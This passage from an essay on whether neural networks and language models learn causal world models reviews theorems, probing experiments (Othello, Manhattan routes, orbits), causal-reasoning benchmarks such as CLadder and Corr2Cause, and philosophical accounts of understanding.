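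Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility. They also assume that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, because if one decision were always best, an agent could adapt perfectly without learning anything.

### Working out probabilities from choices

A hypothetical courier can cross a park by a path or go round it by road. The path is wet with probability 0.8 when a sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off. The path is worth 10 points if it is dry and 0 if it is wet, while the road is always worth 6. An observer knows the point values but not the probabilities, and sees only which way the courier goes.

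1. The observer turns the sprinkler on. The path is now worth 2 points on average, so the courier takes the road. If the observer instead dries the path by hand, it is worth 10 and the courier takes it.
2. The observer mixes these interventions, turning the sprinkler on with probability q and otherwise drying the path. The courier knows q but not which of the two happened. If p is the chance that the sprinkler wets the path, the path is worth 10 − 10·q·p.
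3. The observer raises q from 0 to 1. The courier switches to the road when both routes are worth 6, which happens at q = 0.4/p. The switch comes at q = 0.5, so p must be 0.8.

With the sprinkler off, the courier takes the path, so the observer mixes that intervention with wetting the path by hand. The courier now switches at q = 2/3, which gives a 0.1 chance of a wet path. The two chances differ, so the sprinkler influences the path. The theorem excludes causal loops, so the path can't also influence the sprinkler. For longer chains of causes, the proof works backwards from the utility, one variable at a time.

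A courier with a regret of up to 0.4 points might switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, so the observer's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. Halving the regret roughly halves this range, to between 0.76 and 0.84. Even at a regret of 0.4, the estimate with the sprinkler off is at most 0.16, so the observer can still tell that the sprinkler affects whether the path is wet. If the sprinkler only raised the chance of a wet path from 0.75 to 0.8, the two ranges would overlap and the observer would have to leave the link out.

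Richens and Everitt tested a procedure like this on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which influenced the other. Their simulated agents chose at random whenever both decisions were within the permitted regret. When that limit was 30% of the original difference in utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were not trained networks, so the simulation tests how well the procedure works on agents that stay within the regret limit, but not how often training produces such agents.

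### What the premise requires

Accuracy on one distribution does not meet this premise. If the sprinkler normally runs 30% of the time, the path is wet 31% of the time and is the better choice, so a courier who always takes it has no regret. That choice shows only that the path is wet at most 40% of the time.

Observations from one distribution also can't usually teach an agent to adapt this well. Richens and Everitt consider a predictor trained on unlimited examples of a feature and a label. If it could adapt to every local intervention on either variable, its decisions would reveal which one influences the other. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observations alone usually can't determine this, so no training method can guarantee such adaptation without further assumptions. Unlabelled examples from the changed populations can help, because if intervening on the label changes the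 distribution of the feature, the label must influence the feature.

A predictor that uses only causes can also fail to meet Richens and Everitt's premise, despite having the best worst-case error. They require low regret in every changed environment, including the mildly changed ones where an effect of the target is still useful for prediction. In the earlier linear example, the predictor's error in the training population was 1.0 when 0.2 was possible.

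Their agent also receives a description of each change. They argue that the description makes adapting easier, so anything an agent must learn in order to adapt with it must also be learned without it. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes through senses that are part of the world. The proof still holds, but it covers fewer agents. For example, a courier who can't see the park and gets no report of what has changed can't choose well both when the sprinkler is on and when someone has dried the path.

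The 2024 theorems also don't cover decisions that change the environment, such as most of a robot's actions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version that does.

### A model in the behaviour or inside the agent

The theorems show that an observer can compute a causal model from an agent's choices. As the *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* points out, this doesn't show that the agent uses such a model internally. The courier could follow a stored table that lists the best route for each value of q. The table doesn't contain the chance of a wet path, but the observer could still work out from the courier's choices that it is 0.8. The post compares this to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives a utility function from a person's consistent choices between gambles without showing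 that the person calculates with one.

The theorems therefore don't establish matching steps. They come closer to establishing causal answers, because the agent's policies contain enough information to answer every question about interventions on the variables that influence its utility. But someone has to extract those answers, using a method that requires the list of variables and the utility function. The recovered model also isn't generally enough to answer counterfactual questions.

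### Agents that pursue new goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must learn to achieve many different goals in an environment that stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An outsider can then calculate an estimate P̂ from its choices, with an error of at most:

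|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.03 for goals of 500.

The method gives the agent either-or goals. For instance, an outsider could ask a robot to try a sticking door 100 times and bet in advance on whether it will open more than 30 times. A competent robot's bet indicates whether the chance of opening on each attempt is above or below about 0.3, and repeating the bet with other thresholds narrows the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that this doesn't work for agents that pursue only immediate results, because such an agent can choose optimally without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

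They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents could handle. The error fell even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

The extracted model predicts what the agent's actions will do, but it can contain less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorems. If X influences Y within a single time step, the transition probabilities usually don't reveal the direction of influence. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing the direction, but it needs to know it to adapt to interventions on X and Y. The 2025 proof also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes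 this assumption, and only requires the agent to succeed at goals made up of two different sub-goals.

### A network with an editable Othello board

These theorems all assume an agent that is already competent. Researchers have studied what training for prediction produces by using games, maps and orbits, where they know the true structure. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place pieces on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's pieces. The network learned to predict legal moves, although it was not given the rules or shown a board.

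Probes could read the whole board from the network's internal state. The researchers then edited that state to represent a different board, such as one with a piece flipped, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that they made the edit in several layers, although editing a single layer also had some effect. Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that the board was encoded linearly if each square counted as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

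According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of more than one design on the game and found that all of them learned the board's layout. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts the edits as evidence that the original network learned a representation of the board and used it to make predictions.

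This experiment is stronger evidence for matching steps than the theorems are, because the researchers changed the supposed model and saw the predicted change in output. Some edits produced boards outside the training distribution. But the target here is the set of legal moves, which the board determines exactly. A network trained on noisier data is under less pressure to track the full underlying state.

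### Taxi routes and impossible streets

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a network has learned the rules. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if it predicts exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence. However, a model can fall only slightly short of this standard and may still have learned almost nothing about the rules.

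They then trained networks to give directions between intersections in Manhattan, one turn at a time. Some learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with random changes to the length of each street, and some from random walks. Almost every predicted turn was legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path 97% of the time for pairs of intersections it had not seen together.

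Vafa and colleagues devised two further tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should accept the same continuations after both. When the routes lead to different situations, if a continuation is possible after only one of them, the network should accept it only after that one. A perfect score on either test is 1. They also forced random detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones.

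| Routes in training | Same situation recognised | Different situations distinguished | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the network trained on random walks produced streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Random mistakes did not explain this, because routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate drawing.

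A 2026 reply, *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the network trained on random walks and found a very accurate map of Manhattan. It attributes the bad drawing to the mechanisms that locate the network on the map and guide it from there. This shows the limits of inferring from bad behaviour that a network lacks a model. The theorems prove only that a successful agent must have a model, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a good model could still fail through poor planning. But the reply's findings don't show that the networks trained on shortest routes, which coped much worse with detours, also had a good map.

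The variety of the training data also mattered in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li's networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two had performed about equally on earlier tests. The championship network scored 0.00 on recognising that different openings led to the same board, while the synthetic network scored 0.98. With random legal moves substituted 10% of the time, the championship network completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the synthetic network.

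### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions on held-out data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

They then trained the network further on a small number of examples of a new task, predicting the force on each planet. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have generalised well from these examples, because the force follows from the masses and the distance, but its predictions were poor. The researchers searched for formulas that fitted these predictions and found a different false law for each sample of solar systems. One of these laws made the force depend on a single mass and not on distance. A comparison model that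 received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

The researchers also found that networks trained on Othello games made limited use of the board when learning new tasks. When they trained one to output the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the right set of legal moves. The network had recovered enough of the board for its original task. This is compatible with the earlier editing experiments, which tested whether a network used its board to predict moves, not whether it would use the board to learn something else.

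*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own initially random code. The network therefore had to learn which positions were close together, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to past positions during training so that the networks would learn to correct small errors.

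The networks' internal representations then depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian, because it continues a curve, and the second Newtonian.

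The evidence for a Newtonian model is limited. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

A network that predicts accurately from two positions must compute something close to the acceleration, which in this simulation equals the force per unit of mass. The simulation kept the sun's mass fixed, so it could not test whether a network had learned how the force depends on mass. The researchers probed the network's internal state but did not edit it, so they did not show that the network used its representation of the force.

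The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have favoured the Keplerian one. That network might do worse if something knocked the planet off course, because the earlier positions would then belong to a different ellipse, while the law of gravity would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that learn the mechanism will cope better with unfamiliar cases like this.

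## Do correct answers to causal questions show causal understanding in language models?

Researchers can ask a language model causal questions in plain words, which they couldn't do with the networks trained on orbits or taxi routes. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave large models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. The models chose the right direction far more often than statistical methods do. But the statistical methods work from measurements of both variables, while the language models saw only the names and could use any information about the variables in their training text.

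### The causal parrot argument

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that a language model can answer causal questions correctly by repeating causal facts from its training text. They start from the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that observations alone don't settle what an intervention would do. Text can supply the missing information because it contains statements about causes. A model trained to predict text learns which words tend to follow a question about altitude and temperature, and the right answer is often among them.

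They illustrate this with a known correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel prizes it wins. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of winning many prizes, while poor countries do neither. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate win many prizes, compared with a quarter of all countries. If every country were made to eat more chocolate, the share that win many prizes would stay at a quarter, but someone with data only on chocolate and prizes couldn't rule out a rise to a half. A reader who learns from an article that wealth causes both, and that chocolate has no effect on prizes, can give the right answer without doing any causal inference.

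Zečević and colleagues conjecture that every correct causal answer from a language model arises this way. To prove it, they would have to find the statements that a model learned from and show that repeating them was the best way to reduce its training error. They consider both steps infeasible in practice, so they tested only whether models give the answers that text could have supplied.

Their results were mixed. They asked 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 9 correctly and GPT-4 answered all 20, although an earlier version of the paper was already online and may have been in GPT-4's training data. They also asked about pairs of variables from small data sets with accepted causal graphs, and found that rewording the question could substantially change the graph that GPT-3's answers implied. A model with a stable store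 of causal facts would not be so sensitive to wording, so they call the models "weak parrots".

One of their experiments counts against the strict form of the conjecture. They wrote six short questions using invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six, which has a one in 64 chance of happening by guessing. GPT-4 can't have learned what a Quab causes from its training text, so it had to combine the statements in the question. Even if it learned the pattern of argument from text, it was applying that pattern to new terms rather than repeating a fact.

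The paper also uses two standards for calling a model causal. Under the first, a model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever that answer came from. Under the second, language models can't be causal because they learned from text instead of physical measurements. The second standard would also exclude a person who has read that smoking causes cancer but has never analysed the data.

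Much of the dispute is about how to interpret the results. According to Zečević and colleagues, Kıcıman's team accepts that correlations between causal facts in text are a reasonable explanation of its results. Correctly naming the cause in a familiar pair is therefore good evidence that a model has causal knowledge, but not that it can work out a causal relation nobody has described to it.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

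The hierarchy theorem alone doesn't confine language models to association, contrary to what *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* argues, because text also includes reports of experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that experimental results don't become observational just because a model reads about them.

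They also showed that a system can learn more from records of experiments than the facts in them. They generated records of an expert working with five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph each time. The expert first intervened on each variable and observed what changed, then chose the intervention that would make a specified variable as large as possible. They trained a network only to imitate the expert's actions. D never influenced E in the training records, even indirectly, but in the tests the strongest causal path to E went through D, and the network had to carry out its own interventions to discover this.

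The network came close to the highest possible reward. It could have earned part of that reward with simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far or relying on correlations between the variables. But the researchers found that its choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched four such rules. In another test, only five of ten variables mattered, and a cue indicated which ones. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, including for combinations of variables that had never appeared in training.

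The network could not have identified D's influence on E by recall, because the training records contained no such case. It had learned from the records a procedure for finding such influences. The result doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, since the network got the information about D and E from its own interventions. It did worse when the researchers let it only observe the new system.

This required favourable conditions. The expert always performed experiments sufficient to reveal the causal graph, the network had unlimited fresh demonstrations, and somebody had already divided the system into a few variables with no causal loops. Published text includes badly designed studies and wrong conclusions as well as good ones, so a model that learns from it has less reliable examples to imitate than this network had.

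Lampinen and colleagues tried a related task on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. The model could change an object's properties to find out which one mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered only two of the properties, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded on the third property only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Because the prompt had shown it how to experiment, this is evidence that it could extend a strategy, but not that it would have come up with one on its own.

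### Questions that block recall of facts

Other researchers have written causal questions that a model can't answer by recalling them from memory. Zhijing Jin and colleagues released the best-known set, CLadder, in 2023. It has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on all three of Pearl's levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a program generates the questions by taking a causal graph, computing the correct answer to a query about it, and turning the graph and query into text with a template. According to *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025), some versions of the questions replace a variable with an unrelated one, so that ear shape affects tar in the lungs, and others use nonsense words, as in "zory affects gwet".

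In Vamosi's example, talent and effort both directly affect whether an elite university admits a student. Among admitted students, talent and effort have a correlation of −0.66. Does talent affect how hard these students work?

The answer is no, because the graph is talent → admission ← effort. No path of arrows leads from talent to effort, so changing a student's talent would leave her effort the same. The correlation comes from looking only at admitted students. Suppose half of all applicants are talented, half work hard, and the two are independent. If the institution admits anyone with at least one of these qualities, every admitted student without talent works hard, compared with only half of those with talent. This selection alone produces a correlation of −0.5. In Vamosi's example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 first answered yes because the correlation was strong, then changed its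 answer when another model pointed out the mistake.

CLadder questions supply the causal graph and all the necessary numbers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that they therefore measure how accurately a model carries out a causal calculation. They don't test whether the model would notice that a graph is missing or wrong.

Corr2Cause, the dataset from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), tests the opposite step, from correlations to a causal graph. It has over 200,000 generated problems, each with two to six variables and no hidden variables. Each problem includes a list of which variables are correlated and which are independent, followed by a possible causal relation. The relation counts as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the list.

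Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other. The only causal graph that fits is A → C ← B, so the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. If A and B are instead correlated, but become independent once C is known, three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. The claim is then invalid, because A causes C only in the first graph.

In 2023, models did badly on these problems. Jin and colleagues scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model accepts most of the valid proposals and few invalid ones. GPT-4 scored 29, compared with 20 for random guessing. Training on the problems raised the best score to 95, but that model's score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the proposals, and to 68 when they only renamed the variables, using Z, Y and X for A, B and C. Neither change affects the logic, so the model had learned partly from the wording and the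 letters.

Better instructions produced a more durable improvement. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) gave models a standard causal discovery algorithm and took them through it one step at a time. Five models improved, and the improvement remained when the researchers renamed variables or reworded the questions. The models could carry out the steps, but they didn't have to come up with the algorithm themselves.

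### High scores without the causal graph

Scores on CLadder have risen steeply since 2023. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports the original result for GPT-3.5, and Vamosi reports results for GPT-4 and two open reasoning models. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues tested newer models on 9,866 freshly generated questions. They also trained a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, on superficial features of the questions.

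| System | Accuracy on CLadder questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 52.2% |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step instructions (2023) | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version (2025) | 78.0% |
| Qwen3, 32-billion-parameter version (2025) | 84.2% |
| Random forest on superficial features (2026) | 87% |
| Current reasoning models (2026) | regularly above 90% |

Current models score high enough to have largely solved CLadder, but the random forest shows why these scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning. Many questions about interventions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, and ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time. In the earlier drug example, the same comparison would have led to the wrong policy, because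 physicians gave the drug mainly to patients it helped. Confounding must rarely reverse the answer in these CLadder questions, so a model can do well without considering it.

Nonsense words stop a model from recalling facts about the world, but it can still recall regularities in the test. Clarke and colleagues found that four open language models, which had probably never seen CLadder, scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 labelled questions and above 94% after 16,000. Copies of the data are widely available online, so newer commercial models may have learned the same patterns. Clarke and colleagues can't confirm this, because the developers don't publish their training data, and newer models are also better at reasoning in general.

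They therefore removed the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions. Without these, formal causal inference can't give a unique answer, yet the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models may still use the graph when they have it, because a model that has to answer yes or no without it can rely on the most obvious reading of the numbers, which is usually right in CLadder. More damagingly, Clarke and colleagues report that models with high accuracy on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similar wording and design, where a general ability to do formal causal reasoning should also have worked.

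Results on other recent benchmarks vary. In one set of results from *CausalDS* (2026), which tests causal reasoning by data-science agents, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1% and GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 81.0%. In *CausalGame* (2026), which tests how agents handle problems such as hidden confounding and biased samples, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 and GPT-5.5 about 58, though neither is now among the strongest models.

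### Buying the right evidence

Questions that supply the evidence leave out much of what a scientist does, such as choosing what data to collect. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models a budget to spend on observations or experiments in a simulated system. The models had to find the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects. The variables had random strings for names, so the models couldn't identify the causes from anything they had read.

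To tell direct causes from indirect ones reliably, a model has to hold the other variables fixed. In the earlier example, contact causes infection and infection causes fever. Varying only contact changes the rate of fever, which makes contact look like a direct cause. If the experimenter also fixes whether people are infected, varying contact makes no difference to fever.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 could usually interpret controlled experiments of this kind. It identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks when the researchers supplied such experiments, and in nine when they supplied experiments that left the other variables free. But it rarely ran controlled experiments itself. Even with a budget 125 times larger, only 15% of its attempts included one. The larger budget raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because it tested more variables. Across all the models, 94.5% of the errors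 whose cause the researchers could identify came from poor or missing evidence, and the rest came from misreading good evidence.

Models that gave correct answers also differed greatly in method. In one comparison of six models, the two weakest gathered adequate evidence on only 2% and 5% of the possible causes, but named exactly the correct set of causes in 13% and 33% of tasks. Grading only the final answers would have given them credit for inferences they had no basis to make.

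GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and identified the right causes in every task in one set. Three other models that had never run a controlled experiment began to do so after the researchers gave them a five-step written procedure, but they succeeded in only 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks. A conventional statistical routine that screens the variables and then runs one controlled experiment on each succeeded in 299 of 300 trials with the standard budget. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can choose and carry out a sound method, but the method can be quite mechanical.

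### Unfamiliar games and open research problems

*Causal Discovery Bench* gives the model the variables and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) instead uses small game-like environments where a player has to discover by acting what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

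Recalled facts give little help in a game with unfamiliar rules, so the rise is good evidence that models have become better at learning what their actions do. It is less clear what kind of model of the game they build. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that recorded every state it reached and searched systematically for new ones. On preview versions of the games, it clearly outperformed the best language models of the time. Its record showed what each action it tried did in each state, but contained no general rule for predicting an action's effect in a state it hadn't visited. The scoring penalises exhaustive search by counting actions, so a high score now requires a method that uses fewer actions, though not necessarily an explicit causal model.

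Scores also depend on the test setup. Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The test therefore partly measures the software around the model.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments in AI research. Each experiment is an intervention, in which the researcher changes the data or the training method and sees how the resulting system performs. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, but the same separate coding agent always carries them out, so the model's programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The eight tasks include selecting training data and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and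 have not released them, so a model can't have memorised the solutions.

Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same limits, with at least two experts per task. They used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

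Memorised answers can't explain this, but general knowledge could still explain much of it. Opus 5.5 was trained on a vast amount of text about which changes tend to improve AI systems, and it had access to the internet during the tasks. Human experts also draw on remembered cases, so using such knowledge doesn't rule out causal understanding, but we can't tell from the result how much of the model's success came from learning through experiments and how much from good initial guesses. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. Because they scored the final product, a model could do well by changing several things at once without finding out which change had helped.

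### Recalled facts and recalled methods

Stored causal facts can explain good performance on altitude and temperature, but not how GPT-6 Astra found the causes of an outcome among variables with random names, or how models learned the rules of new games. The strict parrot hypothesis is therefore false for these tasks. A weaker version remains possible, in which models have learned methods from text, such as changing one thing at a time, and apply them to new cases. That would still be inference, as it is when scientists use methods they learned from textbooks and teachers, because the conclusion depends on evidence the model has just gathered.

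A model can fail to use such a method when it should, even if the method is available. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the true causal graph and only had to estimate the size of each effect. Controlled experiments would have been enough, but the model ran none in any of the 15 tasks. Its ability to interpret controlled evidence was therefore a poor predictor of what it would do when it had to collect the evidence itself.

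None of these benchmark studies intervened inside a model while it answered, so they don't establish whether its internal steps match the causal steps in the question. Researchers could test this by writing a second version of the admissions question in which talent does affect effort, finding the part of the model's state that seems to represent this link, and copying it into the model's state while it answers the original question. If the model uses the link to reach its answer, the answer should change from no to yes, although the text still gives the same correlation. The change should also alter its answer about what would happen if a student became more talented, but not its answer about whether talent affects admission.

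Reasoning models complicate such a test because they write intermediate steps and then read them back. A swap made after the model has written "there is no path from talent to effort" might have no effect, even if the model used the internal link to write that sentence. Researchers would also need to intervene on the written reasoning, as Fu and colleagues did with multiplication problems.

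## Under which accounts of understanding do these models qualify?

Philosophers who write about understanding and machine learning often ask whether scientists who use an accurate model can come to understand what it predicts. This is separate from whether the model itself understands. For example, a straight line fitted to case counts may help an epidemiologist understand an outbreak better, though nobody thinks the line itself understands the outbreak.

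### Understanding by means of a model

Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, discusses networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their developers used hardly any knowledge of how weather works. A forecaster can learn from such a network that a storm is coming without learning why. Beisbart argues that to understand why, she needs an explanation that is correct in its main respects, and she must accept it, have good reason to accept it, and be able to reason with it. People who use a network usually don't know whether it contains an explanation, so they can't meet these conditions.

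The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that people can gain understanding from a model whose workings they can't follow. Her main condition, as Buijsman explains in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, is low "link uncertainty", meaning that scientific evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. For a model that predicts infection from fever, this would include medical evidence that infection causes fever and not the reverse.

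Buijsman also considers extracting a causal graph from a predictive network. Such graphs often leave out confounders, so they are at best candidate explanations that need further testing. Even methods designed to find causal graphs can be unreliable. One he describes found the right direction for a true causal link in 54 of 100 runs and the reverse in 35.

A network might also succeed without its users learning anything from it. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes a hypothetical network that predicts well from features for which no human has a concept. Whether such a network would itself understand anything depends on what understanding is.

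### Answering what-if questions

One family of accounts treats understanding as an ability, above all the ability to work out what would happen if things were different. It draws on interventionism, a theory of causation that Woodward (2007) sets out in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X alone, one that affects Y only through X, would change Y. For example, low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. Moving the barometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the reading, and it would not affect the weather, so the reading does not cause the storm. Lowering the reading by lowering the air pressure may bring on a storm, but it is not an intervention on the reading, because the pressure affects the storm directly.

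Knowing the overall effect of an intervention may not be enough to answer further questions. In an example Woodward discusses, birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects cancel exactly, someone who knows only the overall effect will correctly say that the pill makes no difference to the risk on average, but will be wrong about women who could not become pregnant anyway.

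Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a test in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. They would ask an agent for facts about a phenomenon, such as the charge of the electron, then for explanations, and then for answers to what-if questions, such as what happens to the rhythm of a weight on a spring if the spring is stiffer or breaks. The more of these questions the agent answers correctly, the better it understands the phenomenon.

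The best argument for judging understanding by performance is that we already judge people this way. Teachers assess students by examination, without inspecting their brains. If a machine passes the same examination, anyone who denies that it understands has to explain why understanding requires a particular kind of mechanism.

The obvious difficulty is that a model could memorise the answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply to every input, which would pass any examination without working anything out. Barman and colleagues recommend questions whose answers are hard to find in public sources. This helps with real systems, which can't store a reply to everything, although a model can still exploit superficial patterns in the questions, as the random forest did on CLadder. Block's machine would still pass, so someone who holds that understanding is nothing more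 than the ability has to accept that the machine understands or add a condition about how it produces its answers.

The result also depends on which what-if questions the examiner includes. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested models on questions about computer code and reports that the reasoning models of the time were nearly perfect on interventions but got fewer than half of the counterfactual questions right. An examination without counterfactuals would have overrated these models, though newer ones may do much better.

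### Having the right structure inside

An account of understanding could require the internal steps that produce a system's answers to have the right structure. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) defend a view of this kind in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They think understanding means registering how things are connected, and they look for mechanisms that do this. At the lowest of their three levels, a model connects different descriptions of one thing, such as the many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. At the next, it connects separate things into facts, or keeps track of a changing situation such as an Othello board. At the highest, it has a general rule in place of many separate facts.

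Their main example of the highest level is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition that wraps around at 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues found that it had developed a mechanism that turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. They switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and showed that this mechanism had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers.

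The network was equally accurate on its training examples before and after it switched from memorising to using the rule, so reducing training error did not by itself favour the rule. The networks made this switch consistently only when training also penalised large weights. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the network understood the principle after the switch but not before. A supporter of the ability account could reach the same conclusion from the network's performance on unseen sums, without looking inside it. The two accounts have to disagree only about systems like Block's machine, which answer every question correctly but by the wrong means.

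Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the idea of having a structure inside more precise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They argue that a system carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a researcher redescribes the system's internal state. For an internal state to represent something, it must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the state must be capable of being wrong.

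Their example is a task with two shapes and two faces. The system must determine whether the shapes match, whether the faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. Suppose an internal state represents whether the faces match. If a researcher sets it to "no match" while the system is given two smiling faces, the system should respond as though the faces differed.

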